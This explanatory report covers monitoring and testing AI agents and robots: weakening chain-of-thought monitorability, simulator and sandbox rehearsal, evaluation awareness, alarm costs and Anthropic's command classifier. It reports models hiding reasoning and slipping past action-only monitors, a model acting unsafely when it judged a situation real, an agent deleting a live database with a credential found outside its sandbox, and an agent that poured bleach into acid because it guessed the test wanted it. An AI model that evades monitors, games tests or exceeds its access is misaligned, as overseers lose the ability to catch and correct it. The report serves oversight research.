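Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can search it for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to edit a failing test instead of fixing the code. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described such monitoring as a promising but fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

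A chain of thought is most informative when the model must write out its reasoning to do the task and can't easily control what the text reveals. Researchers test the first condition by finding the hardest problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. They test the second by telling a model to do something unusual in its chain of thought, such as leave out certain content, and checking whether it complies.

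In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring test results, with leading models showing little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought.

By December, AISI had concluded from pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that make them monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Its technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

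*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (Ifeng Tech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so these results don't show how often models hide reasoning in normal use. AISI also found that recent models more often got past a monitor that read only their actions.

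The figure suggests that models can now make more complicated decisions without leaving a written trace. It doesn't directly measure danger, because solving a 40-minute math problem isn't the same as planning 40 minutes' worth of sabotage. As this continues, overseers of software agents may have to rely more on activations, as overseers of VLAs already do.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for causes. Models that predict text better after initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they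 become more intelligent.

This creates a conflict between capability and oversight, because better text prediction is one of developers' main aims in initial training. draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, draganover asks all leading developers to publish how text prediction relates to unwritten reasoning in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

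OpenAI acknowledges that both tests are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six tests of what a monitor can learn from the chain of thought without seeing the final answer, such as whether a hint influenced the model. How closely control and monitorability were related depended on the kind of control and on the test. A model that can follow instructions about its reasoning is therefore not necessarily harder to monitor in every situation.

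Even an informative chain of thought may not reach the overseer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed developers' documentation, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A company that deploys an agent may therefore know less than the developer about the agent's reasons.

Designers may also withhold the agent's reasons from a monitor, as Anthropic does with its command classifier. Thea's evaluator likewise judges the robot's work without reading the language model's reasoning. Showing a monitor more reasons doesn't always improve it, because a written reason can mislead.

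### Which agents are easier to see into

A software agent's state is easier to see than a physical agent's, provided that everything that matters is on systems the operator can read. To measure this advantage, researchers could pause both kinds of agent at random moments, ask a monitor factual questions, such as where the cup is or which account a payment will come from, and check its answers against an independent inspection. The questions would also have to cover facts outside the operator's systems, or the test would favor software.

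Single steps are also easier to judge in software, but whole tasks may not be. Almost anyone can check that the cups are in the cupboard, whereas an expert may need hours to check a large change to a program. Both fields could usefully measure the share of accepted results that a later, more thorough review rejects, which was 1.9% in the ten-step example. The review would have to include complaints from outsiders and allow enough time for hidden faults to appear.

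Language-model agents' reasons are currently easier to see because text, unlike a failure score, can express a purpose. This advantage doesn't depend on whether the agent has a body. A robot that gets its plans from a language model, as with Thea, can also have a chain of thought, although the vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves its arm may not.

Researchers could measure how much visible reasons help by comparing a monitor that sees only actions with one that also sees the reasons or activations behind them. For the robot in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, activations raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85. A comparable figure for software agents would require tests in which the agents sometimes do harm, and it would be reliable only if the agents didn't behave differently because they recognized a test. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether written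 reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions, including that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. Each condition depends on the one before it, so when several indicators show problems at once, developers can trace the failure to the earliest condition that wasn't met.

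## How failures can be rehearsed before they happen

Researchers need examples of harmful actions to test whether a monitor catches them. Few occur in ordinary use, and waiting for them would be dangerous, so developers stage them. Robot developers mostly do this in simulators, while developers of software agents use sandboxes.

### Staging a robot's failures

A physics simulator stores the shape, position and speed of every object and calculates how they change over short time steps. A developer can have a simulated arm drop a thousand cups overnight and return to any saved moment to try a different response. Simulators are usually least accurate when objects touch. Whether a gripper holds a cup depends on friction and on tiny deformations where the surfaces meet, and simulators only approximate both. Alt (2026), whose benchmark *SayDo* has AI models control a simulated arm, warns that simulated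 liquids, glass and fabric leave a significant sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and in the world. Simulated cameras also produce cleaner images than real ones unless someone adds glare, blur and sensor noise.

Developers of driverless cars can instead run new software on a recorded drive and change something, such as making a pedestrian step out a second earlier. The scene is realistic because most of it happened, but the recorded road users don't react. If the new software brakes sooner than the car originally did, the car behind may continue along its recorded path and drive through it. Developers can replace recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, but then the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. The cameras also recorded the street only from the original route, so a computer has to generate the view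 when the car leaves it.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a working system, for example by freezing a camera image, delaying messages or shifting a joint sensor's readings. Feng and colleagues suggest judging a robot's ability to recover by how often its fallback routines succeed after an injected fault and how long they take. Engineers can inject faults into a real robot, which avoids the errors that come from simulating friction. But they can inject only the faults they have thought of, usually one at a time, while a real fault such as water in a connector may disturb several sensors at once.

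Researchers stage attacks in similar ways. Li, Zheng and colleagues list 14 physical attacks on the camera systems of robots and cars. These attacks manipulate things like road signs. They list a simulator or game engine among the test settings for five of the attacks, and real-world data for only four.

Random testing rarely produces a crash, so engineers also search for one. A program chooses a sequence of disturbances x₁, …, x_T, such as sensor errors and a pedestrian's movements, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a crash:

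maximize Σ log p(xₜ), subject to the sequence ending in a crash

Suppose a car would hit a pedestrian who runs into the road, which happens in 1 of 10,000 crossings. It would also hit one who hesitates (1 in 50) while a sensor briefly fails to detect them (1 in 100). If hesitation and sensor failure are independent, both happen in 1 of 5,000 crossings, so the search would report that combination first. But nobody knows exactly how often pedestrians hesitate. If the true figure were 1 in 200, the combination would happen in only 1 of 20,000 crossings, and running would be the more likely cause of a crash.

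A newer option is a learned world model, which generates the scene by predicting how it will change after each action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four robot controllers in such a model on four tasks, including grasping a mug and routing a rope. Scores in the model correlated strongly with scores on the real robot, but were slightly higher. A learned model can simulate a rope without hand-written equations, but its predictions depend on its training data. If failures are rare in that data, the model may wrongly show a weak grasp succeeding.

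### How well simulation predicts reality

Developers often use simulators to choose between robot controllers, so one test of a simulator is whether it ranks them in the right order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action (VLA) models on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. Each run changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled.

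The study measures agreement mainly by Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a VLA's real and simulated rank, and n is the number of VLAs, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the visual conditions changed, the VLA that performed best on the real arm came fourth in the simulator VLA-Arena, and the worst came second. The five rank differences were 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so Σd² = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0, which means the simulated ranking did not predict the real one.

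| Simulator | Visual changes | New layout | New wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With only five VLAs, swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes ρ by 0.1, so small differences in the table mean little. REALM's average rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after light extra training on its data. Too much of this training can make a VLA repeat fixed movements, which hides how well it would cope with something new.

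Whether a simulator reveals the right weaknesses may matter more to an overseer. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced performance most, so a team that relied on it might have prepared for the wrong failures.

A simulator can also rank controllers correctly but get their success rates wrong. In *GSWorld* (2025), two controllers succeeded in 50% and 55% of real runs but only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. That simulator overstated failures, whereas the world model described above slightly understated them. A developer who only wants the better controller can ignore such errors, but an overseer needs accurate rates to plan for the number of failures a day. If simulators err in different directions, no single correction will work for all of them.

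The gap between simulation and reality seems smaller when the robot doesn't have to touch anything. *ENACT* (2025) asked a vision-language model about the effects of actions in a scene and found similar accuracy in a simulator and on 960 questions based on real videos. That result comes from one model and three everyday settings, but it suggests that simulators may be better for testing a robot's judgment than its physical handling of objects.

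### Staging a software agent's failures

A developer can copy a code repository, its database and its operating system into a sandbox, where they behave almost exactly like the originals. Copying a file produces another real file, while simulating a physical object such as a cup produces only a description of it. The sandbox copy may still differ from the original in its speed, how many people use it at once and what its passwords give access to.

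An agent may take different steps each time it runs, even in a perfect copy of its environment. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on testing AI agents, therefore argues that tests should establish a range of acceptable behavior instead of expecting one exact result.

Sandboxes can also fail to contain an agent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working in a test copy, but it found a token that worked outside the copy. To rehearse a deletion safely, a developer has to copy the database without copying any credential that gives access to the real one.

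When the agent needs an outside service, testers can build a stand-in, such as a simulated bank that accepts a payment request and returns a receipt without moving any money. They can then tempt the agent, perhaps by leaving an administrator's password in a file or by giving it a programming task in which editing the tests is much easier than fixing the code. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker. They might hide instructions in a web page and rewrite them whenever the agent ignores them.

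Tempting or attacking an agent tests whether it will do harm. Experimenters can test the monitor by writing harmful actions themselves, as Anthropic did for the larger test of its command classifier.

### What nobody can copy

A sandbox can't include the real banks, suppliers and customers an agent will deal with. Mirto and colleagues point out that ordinary software testing assumes testers can hold operating conditions steady with controlled stand-ins. But an agent's behavior also depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses, which testers don't control.

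A stand-in behaves the way its programmer expects the real service to behave. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those requested by programs. Someone who had used the dashboard might have built a simulated Railway that delayed every deletion. In that simulation, an agent that deleted the wrong database would have appeared to do no lasting harm.

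Testers could record a real service's responses and replay them, but this has the same weakness as replaying traffic: the recording contains no response to a request that nobody made at the time. Simulated users also have limits. The operator in SayDo objects up to three times if a model declines a dangerous task, but uses fixed wording and doesn't respond to the model's arguments. Human behavior is therefore hard to reproduce in tests of both physical and software agents.

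Connecting the agent to real services makes a test more realistic, but then the test can affect real people, as AISI's cybersecurity evaluation did.

### When a model recognizes the test

A robot's test can mislead because the simulated physics is wrong, but a language model's test can mislead even in an accurate sandbox, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

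In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A record's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test. The AUROC, here the probability that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

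These figures measure what models can detect when asked, which may differ from what they detect unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit if the models answer honestly. Part of the score may reflect writing style. Among records of real use, differences in which model produced the record accounted for 11% of the variation in how testlike other models rated it, and all of those models rated Claude models' records the most realistic.

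An AUROC of 0.89 is far from certainty, but a model wouldn't need certainty to pass a safety test and then act unsafely in real use. It could behave well whenever it suspected a test and misbehave only when it was nearly sure that the situation was real. Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may take risks if it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

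Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognize a test without writing this down.

Robot developers can measure the sim-to-real gap by repeating a simulated task on a real robot, and more accurate simulated physics should narrow it. Developers of language models can't easily run the matching check, because they would need to know how often the model misbehaves in real use, which is what the test was meant to measure. Making a sandbox more realistic helps only if it removes the cues the model was using to recognize the test.

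### Do robots notice that they are being tested?

Robots that get their plans from a language model could have both problems. SayDo is one of the few tests for this. It gives a model a harmless-sounding instruction in a scene that contains a hazard. In one task, an operator asks for "this afternoon's buffer", a routine laboratory solution, but the two stock bottles hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce toxic chlorine gas when mixed. Each of the 11 tasks comes in six versions, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm.

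Across six models, the share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Nearly all the increase came from the three models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, so testing it only in chat would have made it look safe to use in a robot.

Alt also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Where the reasoning was visible, such signs appeared in 19% of the hazardous runs that asked for a single answer or plan, and in 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Most cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such signs, and too little of the reasoning from OpenAI's two models was visible to judge. Early versions of the benchmark caused suspicion more often because the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt added one or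 two ordinary tasks before it.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other runs. If it suspected a test in a third of runs, for example, the measured rate would be 34%, while the rate in real use might be 39%. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more careful and more suspicious, so the suspicion itself may not have made it safer. In one run, DeepSeek poured bleach into acid after noting that it was probably in a simulated test and guessing that the test "wants the pour done".

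Suspicion also seems too rare to explain why models were less safe when controlling the robot. The unsafe rate was 21% in the single-answer versions and 43% in the step-by-step ones, a difference of 22 percentage points. If suspicion made every model safer by the 15 points seen in DeepSeek, its fall from 19% to 6% would account for only about 2 of those 22 points (0.13 × 15).

The simulated physics probably matters much less in a test of whether the model makes a dangerous decision, such as mixing bleach and acid, than in a test of whether the arm spills the liquid. The simulator attaches a label to each liquid and transfers the label when the robot pours. It doesn't model the chemistry, but the labels are enough to tell whether the decision was dangerous.

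Nobody seems to have measured evaluation awareness in VLAs. A VLA that outputs only movements can't write that it suspects it is being tested. VLAs do perform differently in simulation, but that may be because the scenes look unfamiliar, not because the VLAs recognize a test. A VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations probably wouldn't learn to be more careful during tests, since that training doesn't reward it for doing so. Researchers could check for evaluation awareness by finding a pattern in a VLA's activations that separates simulated scenes from real ones, altering it, and seeing whether the robot becomes more or less careful. Similar experiments on language models have changed their behavior.

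### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfectly realistic test has to be long enough to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to make this chance 5% or less:

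(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If p is 1 in N, they need about 3N trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

In the comparison of simulators, each VLA had five real runs for each task and type of change. Five successes out of five would rule out only failure rates above 45%. Five runs are reasonable for comparing VLAs that fail often, but they can't show that one is safe. The number of trials needed also grows with each failure, to about 4.7N in total after one and about 6.3N after two.

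In 2016 the research organization RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

In February 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving more than four million miles a week. At four million a week, 275 million miles would take about 69 weeks. If Waymo expands from the 3,000 vehicles it had then to the 20,000 it plans, and each drives as much as before, the same distance would take about ten weeks. Waymo would get its evidence sooner, but many more people would be exposed to any fault in the meantime.

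Simulation can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate how often a rare failure happens, by making the events that lead to it common and then correcting for this. Suppose pedestrians run into the road in 1 of 10,000 real crossings, and engineers have them do so in half of 10,000 simulated ones. If the car hits 250 of the 5,000 runners, or 5%, and nobody else, the estimated real rate is 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 5 collisions per million crossings. Observing 250 such collisions on real roads would take about 50 million crossings. But the estimate will be too low if people run into the road more often than the engineers assumed, or if simulated runners are easier to avoid than real ones.

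Developers of software agents can collect trials much faster than developers of robots. To show that an agent deletes the wrong data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, they need 300,000 clean tasks. At ten minutes each, these would take one agent 50,000 hours, but 1,000 copies in separate sandboxes could finish in 50 hours. Real robots would need 50,000 hours of machine time, plus people to reset them. The sandbox trials are useful only if the model behaves there as it does in real use, so if it can tell that it is being tested, even a very long clean record could be weak evidence.

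### Why an update restarts the count

The calculation assumes that every trial tests the same system. After a software update, the earlier results come from a version that is no longer in use. If an update changes only the passenger's display, for example, engineers can argue for keeping some of the old evidence, but it can be hard to know what an update will affect.

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused trouble with school buses only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in the way, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Miles driven before the release could not have revealed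 this fault.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and began replacing it about seven weeks later, on November 5. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week that October. The release therefore covered roughly 14 million miles, about 5% of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. If Waymo changes its driving software every few months, no single version may ever reach that distance at this pace.

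Waymo can also respond to a fault by limiting where its cars drive, which reduces the number of situations its software must be shown to handle. In 2026, one recall concerned cars that might drive into standing water, and another concerned cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. While Waymo worked on new software, it tightened its weather limits in the first case and restricted freeway driving in the second, according to NHTSA.

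### The school-bus recall

Waymo says the correction for school buses passed validation before release, though the recall report doesn't describe the tests. All affected cars had the correction by November 17, 2025. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December and reported no collisions related to the fault.

The incidents continued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Austin's school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board began investigating incidents including two on January 12 and 14. In one January case, a remote assistant had given the car wrong information, so the software may not explain every incident.

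On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo reported finishing its software fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

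Without that number, it is hard to judge how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at two million a week. The 50 weeks between the fix and the query would cover about 200 million miles at four million a week. Even if the fix had cut incidents per mile by 90%, slightly more than half of all incidents would have come after it. These figures are rough because Waymo's mileage changed over the year and school buses don't run in summer.

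A better measure would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met, and how many they passed illegally, before and after the fix. To show with 95% confidence that a version of the software illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

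## When acting on an alarm helps and when it costs more than it saves

Rehearsals can show how often a monitor detects failures, but detecting a failure doesn't prevent it. An alarm helps only if an available response improves the outcome. Acting on an alarm may achieve nothing if the run is already lost, and it may ruin a run that was going well if the alarm is false.

### When a failing run can still be saved

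To find out whether an intervention would have helped, researchers have to compare what happens from the same moment with and without it. Nobody can rewind a real robot, so *RESCUE* uses a simulator. Two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled a simulated arm in 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. *RESCUE* saved the complete state of the simulator and the VLA every 8 or 10 steps, then restored about 10,000 of these states and ran 128,340 alternative continuations, or branches, from them.

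In some branches, the VLA continued as before, with slight random disturbances to its movements. In others, the arm first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, lowered and opened its gripper if necessary, pulled back and settled before the VLA resumed.

Let Q(sₜ, a) be the probability that the robot completes the task in the time left, starting from the state saved at step t and using intervention a. The recoverability horizon is:

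H = max {t : maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) ≥ τ}

The horizon H is the last saved step at which the best available intervention still gives the robot at least a τ chance of recovering. If no saved state qualifies, the run has no horizon. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable state when τ = 0.5.

| VLA and setting | Failed runs | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable with the script |
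|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, at least one of the two responses could have saved 34 of the 66 runs, and neither could have saved the other 32. The same script more than doubled the number of recoverable runs there but reduced it in the two weakened settings. Whether a run is recoverable therefore depends on both the intervention and the robot's state.

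The chance to recover also tends to disappear early. In the first setting, the median horizon was step 44 of 220 if the VLA carried on and step 64 if the script was available too. When the arm dropped the object, the horizon for carrying on had typically passed 34 steps before the drop. A person watching for the drop would have been too late, as were most of the automated monitors' alarms. But an alarm at a random moment would have missed the horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so the lateness reflects the short window as much as the monitors.

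### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Even when a run is lost, stopping it early saves time. Suppose the only response to an alarm is to stop the arm, reset the task and start again. *RESCUE* measures every cost in resets, and assumes that a typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 resets. The calculation needs these quantities:

- p is the share of runs that fail if nobody intervenes.
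- d is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags.
- f is the share of successful runs that it flags, its false-alarm rate.
- c is the cost of one time step.
- T_f is the length of a failed run, and t_d is the average step at which the monitor flags one.
- t_fa is the average step of a false alarm, and T_s is the average step at which the interrupted runs would have succeeded.
- C is the average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes, including resets and new attempts after failures.

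A failed run needs a reset anyway, so flagging it saves only the time that was left, c(T_f − t_d). A false alarm costs a reset and a fresh start, 1 + C, plus the time already spent and minus the time the interrupted run would have taken. The monitor breaks even when its average savings equal its average losses:

p × d × c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + c(t_fa − T_s) + C]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

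f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + c(t_fa − T_s) + C]

One monitor in *RESCUE* raises an alarm when the robot arm has hardly moved for some time. Out of 1,000 runs by OpenVLA-OFT on varied tasks, about 137 would fail. The monitor would flag 121 of them, on average 87 steps before time ran out. Each correct alarm saves about 0.09 resets, or 11 in total, while each false alarm wastes about 1.24. Acting on the alarms therefore breaks even at about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.01%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. These would waste about 78 resets, so ignoring the monitor would have been better than acting on its alarms.

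Even if a detector flagged every failure at the first step (d = 1 and t_d = 0), stopping and resetting would help only if the false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.78% to 3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.02% to 2.39% for π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

In these two settings, none of the real monitors did demonstrably better than never intervening. Yet on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons across four settings. Someone who chose a monitor by those measures could easily have ended up with one that made the robot slower.

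These limits apply to failures that do little harm. Every failure in the experiment was a simulated arm running out of time, so nothing broke and nobody got hurt. If each correct alarm also prevented damage worth one reset, the break-even rate in the worked example would rise from 1% to about 12%, and acting on the monitor's alarms would be worthwhile. Acting on alarms also helps more when failures are common. In a setting where 34% of runs failed, one monitor produced a small net saving. Using the recovery script instead of a reset also cut the monitors' losses by a factor of 3 to 13.

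### Interrupting a language model

A false alarm can also derail a software agent, which has no body to reset. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch an agent and predict whether it would fail. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen failing run higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

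The table shows the results on 100 questions that require facts from several documents. The last column assumes a perfect predictor, so the program interrupts only runs that would otherwise fail.

| Agent's model | Success without interruptions | Best result with interruptions | Limit with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
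| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |

A perfect predictor would add only 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents often failed even after a justified interruption. The real predictor helped none of the three and lowered MiniMax's result by about 26 points.

Nearly all the damage came from interruptions at the agent's first or second step, in runs where it was about to succeed. An agent that had the right answer treated the interruption as a sign that it was wrong and began an unnecessary search. This could trigger further interruptions, up to the limit of three per run, and the agent often failed to recover even with many steps left. The harm came mostly from interrupting at all, since Qwen's success rate was 49% when it was interrupted at random and 51% when the predictor interrupted it equally often.

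Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off with three rates. If p is the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions rescue, and b the share of successful runs that interruptions break, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × b

Interruptions raise an agent's success rate if p > b / (r + b), where p is the share of tasks the agent fails without them, r is the share of those failures they rescue, and b is the share of successes they break. In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of its failures and broke 56% of its successes, so the threshold was 0.56 ÷ 0.68 = 82%. Qwen's failure rate was above that, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best type of interruption raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A developer could use a small trial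 like this to decide whether to turn interruptions on, but few people would deploy an agent that fails nine times in ten.

When interruptions cause more failures than they prevent, the researchers suggest running the agent twice and choosing the better result. Choosing correctly every time would have raised the success rate on the questions to between 68% and 77%. This works for an agent that answers questions, but an agent that makes payments or a robot that handles fragile objects can't act twice and keep the better result.

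### The same score can call for opposite responses

A failure score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not what would happen if somebody did. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both by branching runs of language-model agents, much as *RESCUE* does with robots. From the same point in an ALFWorld task, they let the agent continue in one branch, handed the task to an expert in another, and quit in a third.

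Handing over was the best choice in 46% of states with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed along the scale, so no threshold could separate them. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities didn't help, because it left their order unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the monitor to predict the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure. They tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model taking over after each handoff. The new monitor handed over 35% of the tasks instead of 48%, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%. The improvement was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where intervening could only mean having the same model check its own answer.

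Another weakness of failure scores for coding agents is that they partly measure how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't tell which attempts at either task will fail.

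In the larger collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs on different tasks or by different models. When the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, barely better than guessing. In one replay of recorded runs, stopping bad runs early gave a net benefit only once the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Monitors did better later in a run and with weaker models. Across 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest, which suggests that early warnings may become harder to get as agents improve.

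*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. A predictor based only on how often other models failed a task scored 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's work scored about 0.62. The right response depends on why the run failed. Trying again can fix a run that failed through bad luck, but a task beyond the model's ability needs a stronger model or a person. An alarm that mostly reflects task difficulty therefore goes off on the runs that another attempt is least likely to fix.

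Robot monitors can benefit from a similar shortcut. All the failures in *RESCUE* lasted the full 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could perfectly separate failed runs from successful ones after the runs had ended.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Anthropic's command classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, so it doesn't have to predict whether the task will succeed. It became available in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By November, it was on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

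The agent can read files and edit the project folder unchecked. Calls that the user has specifically allowed in advance also skip the classifier, but Anthropic suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands through. Every other call goes to the classifier's fast stage, which outputs only yes or no. Any call it flags goes to the slow stage, which reasons before it answers, and the program blocks the call only if the slow stage flags it too.

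The classifier checks the call against more than twenty rules that forbid actions such as mass deletion and disabling logs, looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. It has to judge the call by its effects instead of its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the contents of the script.

Anthropic also tested both stages on staged data leaks, shown here beside the error rates given earlier:

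| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | Misses on 1,000 staged data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Better detection of dangerous commands would therefore prevent few of these misses. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then overwrites the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

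Anthropic reports these figures about its own product. It has since strengthened the classifier and says the miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, though it adds that this result doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

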